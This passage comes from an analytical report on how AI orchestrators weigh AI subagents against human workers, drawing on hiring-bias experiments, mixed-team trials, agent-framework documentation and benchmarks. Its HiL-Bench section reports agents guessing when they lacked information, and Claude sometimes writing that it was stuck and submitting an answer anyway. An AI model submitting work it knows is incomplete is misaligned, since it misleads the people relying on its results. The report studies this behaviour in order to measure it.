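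An orchestrator may also favour subagents from its own company if, for example, Claude prefers text by Claude and GPT prefers text by GPT. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this with 21,828 choices from the same data. The models chose their own product descriptions 78.8 percent of the time and those of the other models 77.5 percent of the time. Across all three types of item, the difference was 1.9 percentage points.

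To test whether this difference could be due to chance, Żatuchin reshuffled which model counted as the author's own in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of them, or 14 percent, the difference was at least as large. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a true difference of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and has a business interest in the answer, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

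The reanalysis does not overturn the original finding. All five models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. They all seem to prefer model-written text, so a person who writes her own pitch would be at a disadvantage with any of them. However, the five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin cites other studies in which models grading answers favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points. An orchestrator that grades its subagents' work could have that bias even if it judges their pitches fairly.

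Żatuchin also found that the order of the options strongly affected the models' choices. In a typical run with the necessary records, a model picked the same position in both orders for about 40 percent of the items, so order rather than text decided those choices. An orchestrator that always lists its subagents before its freelancers could therefore exclude people without any preference for AI. Laurito and colleagues balanced out the effect by showing each pair in both orders, and an orchestrator could do the same with little extra computation.

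None of the items in these experiments was a worker. It is reasonable to expect the same preference to affect how models choose between bids, but a bid also includes a price and a track record, and the betting experiment suggests that newer models take track records into account.

### What a few early results can do

An orchestrator that hires repeatedly can learn from its results, but it can also draw a conclusion too early. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a hiring game that psychologists had already tried on people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional town whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, and one applicant from each group. The player picks an applicant,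 learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did.

Every applicant, whatever their group, has a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this. If a Tufa doctor does well, the player may hire another Tufa doctor next time, and soon the town has only Tufa doctors.

Wu and colleagues measured this sorting with an index that is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly across four types of job and 2 if each group works in only one. Hiring at random gives about 0.25, since 40 hires rarely split evenly. People scored 0.84. The leading language models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Within each model family, newer and larger models sorted more.

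The groups ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, which suggests that the models learned most of the pattern from early results rather than from training. A test that asks a model about each group only once would therefore miss the problem.

The sorting didn't lower the models' scores, because all the applicants were equally good. A player who has found something that works 90 percent of the time has little reason to try anything else. But the same habit leads to worse results when the untried worker is better. Suppose the bike firm's orchestrator has a series of legal questions, which the subagent answers correctly 80 percent of the time and the lawyer 95 percent. It switches workers after each failure and stays with the first one to succeed. If it tries the subagent first, it will settle on the subagent about 81 percent of the time. If it tries the lawyer first, it will settle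 on her about 96 percent of the time. The subagent will usually go first because it is cheaper and faster to try.

Generalising from one result is also more reasonable for identical copies of a subagent than for people. An orchestrator that treats people as a single group, as the models treated the Tufa, could penalise all freelancers for one freelancer's late report.

The hiring game didn't include AI workers, so applying its results to subagents is an inference. That inference also depends on the orchestrator's memory. An orchestrator that starts each job with no record of earlier ones can't lock in a preference across jobs, but it also can't learn that the lawyer is good. One that keeps notes on its past hires is more like a player in the game.

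Reasoning before answering only slightly reduced how much the models sorted the applicants, and making their answers more random mostly had no clear effect. Lowering every applicant's chance of success to 10 percent made most models try more options, which suggests that lock-in is worst when the first choice is usually good enough, as is likely for an orchestrator with a competent subagent.

Better information about individuals helped more. In a related task, where models placed refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the sorting index by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and the shape of a tattoo. A freelancer's specialism and past jobs might therefore lead an orchestrator to judge her as an individual, though some models still relied partly on the group.

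The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety. For each hire, the mayor offered 1/(1 + n) extra points, where n was the number of earlier hires from the same group for that type of job. The first hire from a group therefore earned one extra point, the second half a point, and so on. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted less than random hiring would. Asking them to be fair had a weaker and less consistent effect.

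A bonus for variety could also ease the cold-start problem that Pallais studied among human employers. But Wu and colleagues warn that if the groups really differ, rewarding variety can reduce successful hires. The bonus would need to be large enough to make an orchestrator test people, but small or brief enough to let it act on the results.

### The costs these experiments left out

None of these experiments varied the time or money needed to monitor a worker, check the work or wait for it. In the betting experiment, the model saw ten outcomes for free and placed one bet. The hiring game gave immediate, free feedback. Collins and colleagues told their managers to assume the person and the AI would take equally long, and gave them the accuracy gap in advance, so there was nothing to check. The employee was already on staff, and the managers didn't have to find her, brief her or agree on a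 fee.

The experiments can therefore detect some kinds of bias, but they can't show whether models correctly weigh the time and money that using people takes. A model might assess a lawyer's record perfectly and still refuse to wait an hour for her, or wait two days for an answer worth a few dollars.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) comes closest to testing this. Each agent must choose the cheapest supplier, out of four, that can deliver on time, but the client hasn't said how soon it needs the delivery. The agent can search for the answer in a packet of documents or ask the client. The experiment varies the cost of a search and whether the client is available always or only about a quarter of the time.

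This makes human attention scarce, as in a real firm. But the "client" is a script that states the requirement when it answers, and nobody else does any of the work. Because fixed rules decide when each agent searches and when it asks, the results can show which rules work well, but not whether a language model would be too reluctant to wait for a person.

No known experiment gives a model this choice and varies what the human worker costs to use. One would be fairly easy to run with the numbers from the $100 example. If an undetected mistake costs an extra $300, the lawyer is worth $36 and the subagent $17, a difference of $19. An experimenter could add a gradually rising charge for each hour of delay. A model that weighs the costs correctly should switch to the subagent when the lawyer's extra delay costs $19. If it switches at $5, it is biased against her, and if it switches only at $40,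 it is biased in her favour. The experimenter could also vary the price of a second opinion on her work or of each message asking about her progress.

Repeating the test with two AI workers, one of them slow and expensive, would show whether any error comes from how the model weighs delay or from the word "human". Another version could leave the delay out of the prompt, so that the model has to estimate how long a lawyer takes. Real orchestrators will often have to make that estimate, and the existing experiments don't show how accurately they do this.

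## Trials of AI managers running mixed teams

Unlike the choice experiments, a few trials have workers complete whole tasks, so researchers can compare what people add with how long they take. In one trial, a language model manages a simulated office. The others use real freelancers and experts, but the companies that ran them sell human work.

### A simulated office

Masters and colleagues tested their Manager Agent in Manager Agent Gym, a simulator with 20 jobs, such as launching an airline route, negotiating a contract or planning a marketing campaign. Each job has a graph of tasks, a team of AI workers and simulated people, and a set of rules. The manager can take up to 100 actions per run, such as assigning a task, splitting it or sending a message. Language models then score the results against a list of deliverables.

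The researchers built three managers on GPT-5 and ran each one five times per job. The step-by-step manager reasoned before every action. The assign-all manager read the task list once, gave each task to the worker who seemed most suitable, and did nothing more. The third manager picked its type of action at random. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Manager | Goal completion | Adherence to rules |
|---|---|---|
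| Random | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Step-by-step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Assign-all | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The step-by-step manager's runs lasted 46.9 simulated hours on average. Masters and colleagues trace the delays to human tasks that blocked later ones. DeepFlow, the company behind the simulator, explains in its *Technical Architecture* that a task can't start until every task it depends on is complete, so one slow worker can delay the tasks that follow.

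Masters and colleagues compare the 46.9 hours with 2.7 hours for the random manager, but that manager completed none of its tasks. The assign-all manager is a better comparison. It worked with the same teams and was much faster in 16 of the 20 jobs, saving about 83 hours on the marketing campaign. Much of the delay therefore came from how the step-by-step manager organised the work, and can't be put down simply to having people on the team. That manager kept splitting tasks and adding dependencies, and each new dependency is another point where work may have to wait for a person. (Continuing with other work in the meantime is one possible remedy.)

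The designers also chose how slow the simulated people would be. According to DeepFlow's *Comprehensive Library Documentation*, each simulated human has an availability schedule, an hourly rate, limits on capacity, and some random variation in performance. Tasks have estimated durations. If the designers had made the people twice as fast, the delays would have shrunk without any change in the manager. The 46.9 hours therefore show how a delay spreads through a project, but don't measure how long real people take.

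The GPT-5 manager made 2,882 assignments, but Masters and colleagues don't report how many went to people. The teams also differ in how much work they leave for people. In DeepFlow's *Legal Contract Negotiation*, seven AI workers draft and negotiate, and four simulated executives join later, mainly to approve the result. DeepFlow's *Mnc Workforce Restructuring* has four AI workers and five simulated people, including a communications lead who drafts letters and a benefits lead who designs severance terms. A low human share of assignments in the contract negotiation would be weak evidence of the manager's preferences, because the designers had already given most of the drafting to AI.

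The trial also had no AI-only team, so it can't show whether what the people contributed justified the wait. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* comes closer to testing this by adding simulated human collaborators to AI agents. Across 1,482 sessions, adding relevant collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating their contributions. Poor organisation can therefore reduce quality as well as cause delays. Both studies may understate what people add, because simulated people can't supply knowledge that only a real person has, such as what a Danish dealer said on the phone.

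### Experts, freelancers and an agent on the same tasks

The data company Toloka tested its service Tendem with real people doing the human share of the work. In Tendem, an AI agent handles routine steps and a human expert checks, corrects or takes over the rest. The paper *Tendem* (2025) compares the service with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and with freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork on 94 tasks in sales, operations, marketing and analysis. Typical tasks were collecting business contacts, writing market research reports and building dashboards.

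A human expert graded each result without knowing which system had produced it. "Good" meant that a client could use it as it was.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Upwork freelancers | Tendem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "Good" | 40.4% | 53.2% | 74.5% |
| Rated "Bad" | 36.2% | 21.3% | 8.5% |
| Median wait before work began | None | 4.6 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Median total time | 0.1 hours | 35.0 hours | 16.4 hours |
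| Average total time | 0.2 hours | 52.7 hours | 25.7 hours |
| Median cost | Subscription | $50 | $32 |
| Average cost | Subscription | $48 | $69 |

These are the clearest measurements of human delay in any of the trials. A client who hired a freelancer typically waited a day and a half for work the agent delivered in about six minutes. Finding a freelancer and getting the work started took a little over a quarter of the average wait. The rest was execution time, which probably included nights and hours spent on other clients' jobs. Tendem roughly halved both parts, so a ready pool of experts can remove much of the delay, but its 16-hour wait was still far longer than the agent's.

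The extra quality is worth the wait only if a good result is valuable enough to the client. Suppose a "Good" result is worth V dollars, any other result is worth nothing, and the agent costs almost nothing per task. Tendem is then the better choice if 0.341 × V is more than its average cost of $69, which requires V to be above about $203. If each hour of delay costs the client $1, the threshold rises to about $278. For the freelancers, the thresholds are about $375 without a charge for delay and $785 with it. By this measure, the agent would be the best choice for a cheap contact list, even though it fails more than half the time.

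Toloka says Tendem's cost is comparable to freelancers' and points to its lower median. But a firm that buys hundreds of tasks pays the average, which was 44 percent higher because a few tasks needed a lot of expert time. Toloka's figure also covers only labour and computing, so a client would presumably pay a margin on top.

The freelancers may have been weaker than those a careful client would choose. Toloka preferred the cheapest applicants with a success score above 80 percent, and also considered promising newcomers. The freelancers still outscored ChatGPT Agent by 13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Only one person graded each task, though many tasks were spot-checked.

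The test also can't isolate what Tendem's experts contributed, because Toloka didn't run Tendem's AI agent alone on the 94 tasks. Part of the 34-point lead over ChatGPT Agent could come from better software. The tasks left out much of the work the bike firm might need a person for. Toloka avoided legal and medical advice, and only one task involved interviewing customers or collecting their feedback.

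### Agents with an expert reviewer

Upwork has tested having its freelancers review AI agents' work. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave three agents 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. An expert wrote 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria for each job, and the job counted as complete only if the result met every criterion rated critical or important. An agent that failed could receive an expert's comments on each criterion and try again.

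| Agent | Jobs completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Feedback appears to help most in data science, where Claude's completion rate rose from 64 to 93 percent, but that category had only 14 jobs, so the increase represents about four jobs. In engineering and architecture, which had 91 jobs, Claude also completed about four more with feedback, which raised its rate from 56 to 60 percent. GPT-5's rate in that category rose from 30 to 51 percent. Completion rates in admin support were low for every agent. Claude completed 21 percent of those jobs alone and 27 percent with feedback, while the other two each completed 6 percent alone and no more than 18 percent with feedback.

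It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the experts. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* points out that Yi and colleagues didn't let the agents retry the failed jobs without feedback. Some second attempts might have succeeded without it.

The time figures are also incomplete. People Managing People reports that runs with human guidance took 14.5 minutes and runs by the agent alone took 3.6. But according to VentureBeat, the freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each review, so the 14.5 minutes can't include all of their time. Upwork had also recruited the reviewers in advance. An orchestrator that had to find a reviewer might wait hours, as Toloka's clients did.

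Yi and colleagues give a formula for when the more expensive method is worthwhile. It is the better choice when the value of a completed job is above

V* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L),

where c_H and s_H are the cost and success rate of the more expensive method, and c_L and s_L are those of the cheaper one. If a reviewer charges $60 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $20. Dividing this by Claude's gain of 11.5 percentage points gives a threshold of about $174. If Claude could have gained 5 of those points by simply trying again, the review adds only 6.5 points and the threshold is about $308.

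Such simple jobs make up less than 6 percent of the value of work sold on the platform, according to a press release from Upwork (2025). Upwork reports on the project's website that 90 percent of the budgets were between $10 and $200. If a completed job is worth about what the client paid for it, the review is worth buying only near the top of that range. However, the formula leaves out the benefit of learning from a review whether the job has failed. A client who used Claude without a review would have received a faulty result three times out of five, perhaps without noticing.

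Yi and colleagues' simulation suggests using agents alone for low-value tasks, agents with human feedback for medium-value tasks, and people alone for the most valuable ones. The suggestion to use people alone has the weakest support, because no freelancer redid the 322 jobs under the same grading. Upwork had picked jobs that freelancers had already completed successfully, so the sample can't show how often freelancers fail. Upwork also acknowledges that the test doesn't measure tone or style, so a "complete" job may fall short of a professional's work.

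The reviewers were closer to approvers than contributors because they only commented on the agent's work, which limited what they could add. One sample job on Upwork's website asks for two to four marketing contacts at each of a list of American app companies. People Managing People reports that the agent failed this job both alone and with guidance. This was probably because the agents had no web access. A reviewer could point out that an email address was missing, but someone still had to find it, which a human contributor could have done.

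Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. Toloka sells Tendem, and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers. No independent group is known to have repeated either test.

### When it pays to choose between workers

All these trials assume that it matters who gets each task. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, examine when that is true. They divide tasks into types and give each worker, human or AI, a probability of success on each type. They then measure the value of orchestration as the ratio

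C_max / C_rand.

C_max is the success rate when each type of task goes to the worker best at it, and C_rand is the success rate when the orchestrator chooses workers at random. If all the workers are equally good at each type of task, their ratio is 1 and choosing carefully does not improve accuracy.

Suppose half of the bike firm's tasks are price checks, which the subagent gets right 95 percent of the time and a human analyst 85 percent. The other half are legal questions, which the subagent gets right 75 percent of the time and the analyst 95 percent. Assigning tasks at random would get 87.5 percent right, while sending each task to the better worker would get 95 percent, so the ratio is about 1.09. The analyst alone would get 90 percent right, so careful assignment adds 5 points over the best single worker, which is a more useful comparison than random assignment.

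The paper's theorem links the ratio to how different the workers are. Its proof uses a case with one perfect worker and many others who each succeed with probability 1 − ε. A random choice almost always picks one of the others, so the ratio approaches 1/(1 − ε). If the others succeed 80 percent of the time, it approaches 1.25. With ten workers, random choice succeeds 82 percent of the time and the ratio is about 1.22. The theorem guarantees only that such cases exist and doesn't show how much an orchestrator would gain with a typical team. The perfect worker in the proof could be a person or an AI.

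Differences in cost can also make the choice of worker matter, but Bhatt and colleagues' method of accounting for cost would disadvantage people. They divide each worker's expected accuracy by the worker's cost and choose the worker with the highest result. For a single type of task, their accuracy measure is the success rate squared. In the $100 example, the subagent scores 0.80²/3, or about 0.21, and the lawyer scores 0.95²/44, or about 0.02. She would have to cost less than about $4.23 to be chosen, however much a mistake would cost the firm. If an orchestrator used this formula for high-stakes work, the formula's bias would exclude her even if the data on both workers were perfect. Bhatt and colleagues do allow for separate constraints that would override the score, such as a rule that only people may handle high-risk tasks.

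They also ran an experiment in which 60 people answered multiple-choice mathematics questions, earning 10 points for each correct answer. Participants could buy an answer from an AI for 3 points or from a "human agent" for 7. The AI was a Llama model that got 62 percent of elementary, 44 percent of high school and 51 percent of college questions right. The human agent was as accurate as the average person in a pilot study, who got about 80, 55 and 44 percent right at those three levels.

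| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No help (pilot study) | 59% |
| Free choice of whether to buy an answer | 58% |
| Suggestions from the orchestrator | 61% |
| Suggestions, plus a forced purchase after a mistake | 65% |

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that people are poor at deciding when to hand over a question and that orchestration helps. The evidence is fairly weak, because each group had only 20 people and the standard errors are about 3 to 4 points. The percentages also leave out what the answers cost. On a college question, an average participant could expect to gain 4.35 points by answering it herself or 2.1 by buying the AI's answer, and to lose 2.65 by buying the human's. The human agent had no advantage over her in accuracy or cost, so there was little reason to use it, as the theory predicts.

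### How better AI changes the results

Most of the AI systems in these trials date from 2025, and agents have improved quickly since. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, tests agents on real freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It measures how often human judges rate an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's. *Can AI Agents Replace Freelancers?* (Yanakiev, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 15.8 percent by 7 September 2026.

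For simple jobs like those in UpBench, better agents leave fewer failures for a reviewer to fix. Feedback turned about 19 percent of Claude's initial failures into completed jobs. If a newer agent completed 80 percent of the jobs alone and feedback still fixed the same share of failures, reviews would raise the completion rate by less than 4 points. A job would then have to be worth more than about $520, up from $174, for a $20 review to cover its cost. Giving the agents web access would probably have a similar effect. But better agents may also make better use of feedback. Of the jobs each agent tried again, Claude completed 23 percent and the other two 18 to 19 percent, even though Claude also did best alone.

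As agents improve, they will also attempt the complex jobs that Upwork left out because agents were unlikely to complete them. Reviewers could be worth more on those jobs, where failures are common and budgets are probably larger.

Better AI models could strengthen or weaken the case for using Tendem. If a stand-alone agent produced "Good" work 60 percent of the time and Tendem stayed at 74.5 percent, the service would be worth its cost only for results worth more than about $477. But Tendem also runs on an AI agent, so its quality might rise too, or its experts might have less to correct. Better models would do less to shorten the wait for an expert who is awake and free.

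A better model doesn't necessarily reduce waiting in Manager Agent Gym. Masters and colleagues repeated the step-by-step trial with the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5 completed more of the goals, but it also added 234 dependencies between tasks and checked on progress 15 times, compared with 9 dependencies and 126 checks for GPT-4.1. More detailed planning can prevent mistakes, but it also creates more points where a late person holds up the work. If AI workers get faster while the simulated people work at the same speed, the people will account for a larger share of the total time.

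The mathematics experiment is the most outdated. A current model would answer nearly all of its questions correctly, so buying the AI's answer would earn almost 7 points on average, more than the average participant could expect from answering a high school or college question herself. She would still do better answering elementary questions herself, since her own answer is free and right 80 percent of the time, but she would have no reason to buy the human agent's answer to any question.

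## How agent software treats people by default

The trials put people on the team and gave the AI manager a way to assign them work. A firm that builds its own orchestrator gets only the options its software provides, which may not include assigning work to people. Exclusion by default is the easiest of the three explanations to check, because the software's documentation is public.

Developers usually build orchestrators with a framework, a kit of ready-made code for running agents. Four widely used ones are LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit), Microsoft Agent Framework and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Agents also rely on shared protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents with different owners exchange tasks.

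### Starting a subagent and reaching a person

The contrast is clearest in the Claude Agent SDK. According to Anthropic's documentation, the main agent can start a built-in general-purpose subagent at any time, even if the developer has defined none. Developers can add specialised subagents with short descriptions, which Claude uses to match them to tasks. Subagents run in the background by default, so the main agent can keep working until its next step needs a subagent's report.

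Claude reaches a person by requesting permission for an action or using a tool for asking questions. Anthropic says execution pauses in both cases until the person answers. If replies are slow, the developer can have the program save its session, exit and resume later. The question tool allows up to four multiple-choice questions at a time, with two to four options each, and the developer can add a box for free text. This format suits "Which of these price lists should I use?" much better than "Phone these ten dealers and write up what they tell you." Subagents can't use the question tool.

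Pausing for people but not for subagents makes it harder to involve people. An orchestrator that halts for two days while it waits for the interviewer also delays web research that doesn't depend on her. A developer can write a custom tool that sends her the request and lets the agent continue, but using a subagent doesn't require that extra work.

The other frameworks also pause for people. In LangGraph, a developer defines a job as a graph of steps, and a step can run a smaller graph that contains another agent. The developer can add a pause to request any kind of data from a person, and LangGraph saves the job's progress and waits indefinitely. When the person answers, LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, warns developers that actions in that step before the pause may run again. A carelessly built orchestrator could therefore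 email the interviewer twice. LangChain also advises checking prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, because they may have changed.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, an agent can hand its work to another agent or call one as a tool. People serve mainly as approvers. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel a customer's order. The run pauses until someone approves or rejects the action, even if a nested agent proposed it.

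Microsoft's framework is more flexible. A step in a workflow can send a request to a human operator and specify the type of answer it needs. In Microsoft's example the operator guesses a number, but a developer could request a paragraph on Danish road rules the same way. The framework saves unanswered requests along with the rest of the job.

| Software | How an orchestrator starts a subagent | How it reaches a person | Does work stop during the wait? | Can it list a person as a worker? |
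|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Runs a smaller graph inside a step | Pauses and asks for data or approval | Yes, and it can resume later | No built-in listing |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Hands over to an agent or calls it as a tool | Requests approval for an action | Yes, and it can resume later | No built-in listing |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Runs agents in a workflow that the developer sets up | Sends a request or asks for approval | Yes, and it can resume later | No built-in listing |
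| Claude Agent SDK | Calls the Agent tool, which works in the background | Asks a multiple-choice question or requests permission | Yes, and it can resume later | No built-in listing |
| A2A | Sends a task to another agent | The other agent marks the task as needing input | The task waits, but the sender can continue | Skills only, in a format meant for agents |
| MCP | Has no method of its own, but can connect to tools that do | A tool asks the user through the application | The tool call waits | No built-in listing |

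### A listing with skills but no price

A2A comes closest to letting an orchestrator compare people with subagents. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines as a description of the agent's identity, capabilities, skills, communication methods and security requirements. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists required and optional fields, including a name and a list of skills, but none for price or availability. Two firms could agree to add this information through a protocol extension, but other firms' orchestrators might not be able to read it.

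These fields don't require the worker to be an AI. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows for very long tasks and doesn't require agents to reveal how they work. The interviewer in Copenhagen could publish a card that offers phone interviews, accept a task on Monday and return her notes on Wednesday. She could also turn work down, since the Agentic AI Foundation notes that version 1.0 has a status for rejected tasks. But she would need a web service that follows the protocol. Few freelancers would set one up alone, though an agency could do it for hundreds of them.

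### Asking for help and assigning work

Zhu and Cai reviewed the literature up to the end of August 2026 and describe agent-to-human delegation as "an escalation pattern, not a settled protocol". Agents ask people for missing information, credentials or approval, but Zhu and Cai found no general protocol for recruiting people, paying them, setting priorities and verifying their work across institutions.

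The documentation largely supports them. All four frameworks can put a question or a proposed action to someone already involved in the job, but they leave the developer to work out who else could help, what that person charges and when they are free.

Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product for building agents, is a partial exception. Microsoft's *Introducing request for information in Copilot Studio agent flows* describes a step that sends one or more named people a message and fields to fill in. An employee who supplies the margins that Danish dealers expect contributes to the report. But the developer names these people when setting up the step, so the orchestrator doesn't weigh them against a subagent.

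AutoGen, an older framework, went further. Zhu and Cai note that it allowed an agent to be backed by a model, a tool or a person, so a developer could give people and AI workers the same place in a team. Researchers have also proposed presenting people to an orchestrator as tools. Leaving people out of an orchestrator's options is therefore a design choice rather than a technical limit.

Escalation to people is becoming more standardised. MCP and A2A both have ways to request input during a task. AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, defines the process in more detail. Its *Interrupts* specifies that the run ends when the agent needs a person, and a new run begins with the person's response. Zhu and Cai's claim is therefore more accurate for hiring people than for asking them questions. Some platforms already let agents hire people, but each sets its own terms.

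An orchestrator with only the standard settings can therefore exclude outside contributors, even if its model would otherwise assign them work. It is unclear how many firms add their own way to assign work to people, so the documentation can't show how common this exclusion is.

### Guessing instead of asking

An agent may not ask a person for help even when it has an easy way to do so. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They work at Scale AI, which supplies human experts to AI developers and so has an interest in showing that agents need people.

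For each task, human annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of necessary information. Information was missing in 42 percent of cases, the request was ambiguous in 36 percent, and there were contradictions in 22 percent. A query with missing information might ask for "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining how quick. The agent could not work out the answers from its files, but it could get them with a tool called ask_human.

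Most gaps became apparent only once the agent started work. On the database task, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 percent of the gaps when it had the question tool and could inspect the database, but only 11 percent when it had the tool and couldn't inspect the database. A client who invites questions only at the start of a job would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The researchers scored the questions in two ways. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about successfully. They combined them as

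Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions has 80 percent recall but only 8 percent precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent. An agent that resolves the same four gaps with five questions has an Ask-F1 of 80 percent. Both fail the task, because a correct solution requires all the missing information.

The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

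| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The agents misjudged when they needed someone else's knowledge, which is closest to biased exclusion. Delay or expense can't explain these results, because the tool answered at once and for free. Nor can a missing option, because their instructions mentioned that a knowledgeable colleague was available. But the study didn't include an equally knowledgeable AI colleague for comparison, so the agents may be just as reluctant to ask an AI.

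The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task, although the average task had four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task, but only 36 percent of them addressed a gap. Claude sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 45 percent of one group of Claude's failures on database tasks where it had no way to ask questions. When Claude had a tool for asking, the figure was 40 percent, or 8 of 20 failures.

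The "human" in the test was a language model that matched each question against a list of gaps and replied only "irrelevant question" if it found no match. A real colleague might understand a vague question or mention something the agent hadn't asked about. The language model also missed about 9 percent of valid questions in a separate check. If those misses are independent, an agent that asks one good question about each of four gaps has about a 69 percent chance of getting all four answers without rephrasing. The test may therefore understate how well agents would do with a cooperative person.

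Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with about 80 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77 percent. These appear to be shares of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38 percent there but 24 percent across both domains in the original paper, so the test or the scoring has probably changed. Still, Claude's score on the leaderboard doubled between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2, although Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than the models before them.

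### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a new gap and lost 0.1 points for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had asked about.

For a task with four gaps, a successful question therefore earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and a wasted one loses 0.1. If p is the chance that a question hits a new gap, asking raises the expected score when 0.55p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), which means p must be above about 15 percent. If a wasted question lost 0.5 points, the threshold would be about 48 percent. The penalty in effect determines how likely a question must be to succeed before the model asks a person, and a developer who sets it too high will teach the model to guess.

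Elfeki and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 points on software tasks, and that the model also solved more tasks. Training on one type of task improved its questions on the other, which suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps. But each test used only 30 new tasks. The reward also didn't depend on how long an answer took, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would learn to ask sensibly when a reply takes two days.

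### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Agents in everyday use do ask for help, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In a sample of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

Anthropic used Claude to classify why it had stopped.

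| Reason Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

Most of these stops asked the person to direct the work or permit it. Requests for diagnostic information and test results come closest to seeking a human contribution, because the person may have had to run something and report what happened. But Claude was still asking a user already at the keyboard rather than hiring someone.

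People may be less involved in each step of harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent in highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may give agents more freedom. This is compatible with more questions on complex tasks, because the involvement figure counts individual actions and the question figure counts stops in a conversation.

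Agents' work can improve even as people intervene less. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The data cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the actions by customers' agents were in software engineering. They also don't measure whether Claude asked questions at the right moments, which HiL-Bench is meant to measure.

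### Escalating to a stronger model

An agent can also ask for help without involving a person. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, describes a design in which a weaker model hands a task to a stronger one partway through its answer. As it writes, the software estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right. In the simplest version, it escalates when that chance falls below

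q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

Here q is the stronger model's success rate, γ is the cost of escalating, including delay, and L is the cost of a wrong answer. The last term is the cost of finishing the current answer (T − t remaining steps at κ per step) divided by L, and it falls to zero when the answer is complete.

The same rule can compare a stronger model with the lawyer from the $100 example. Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time and costs $5, while the lawyer is right 95 percent of the time and costs $44. If a wrong answer costs $100, a subagent that has finished its draft should escalate to the model when it is less than 85 percent sure. If the lawyer is the only option, that threshold falls to 51 percent. When both are available, the lawyer is the better choice only if a mistake costs more than $780. An orchestrator could therefore escalate often and correctly but seldom to a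 person.

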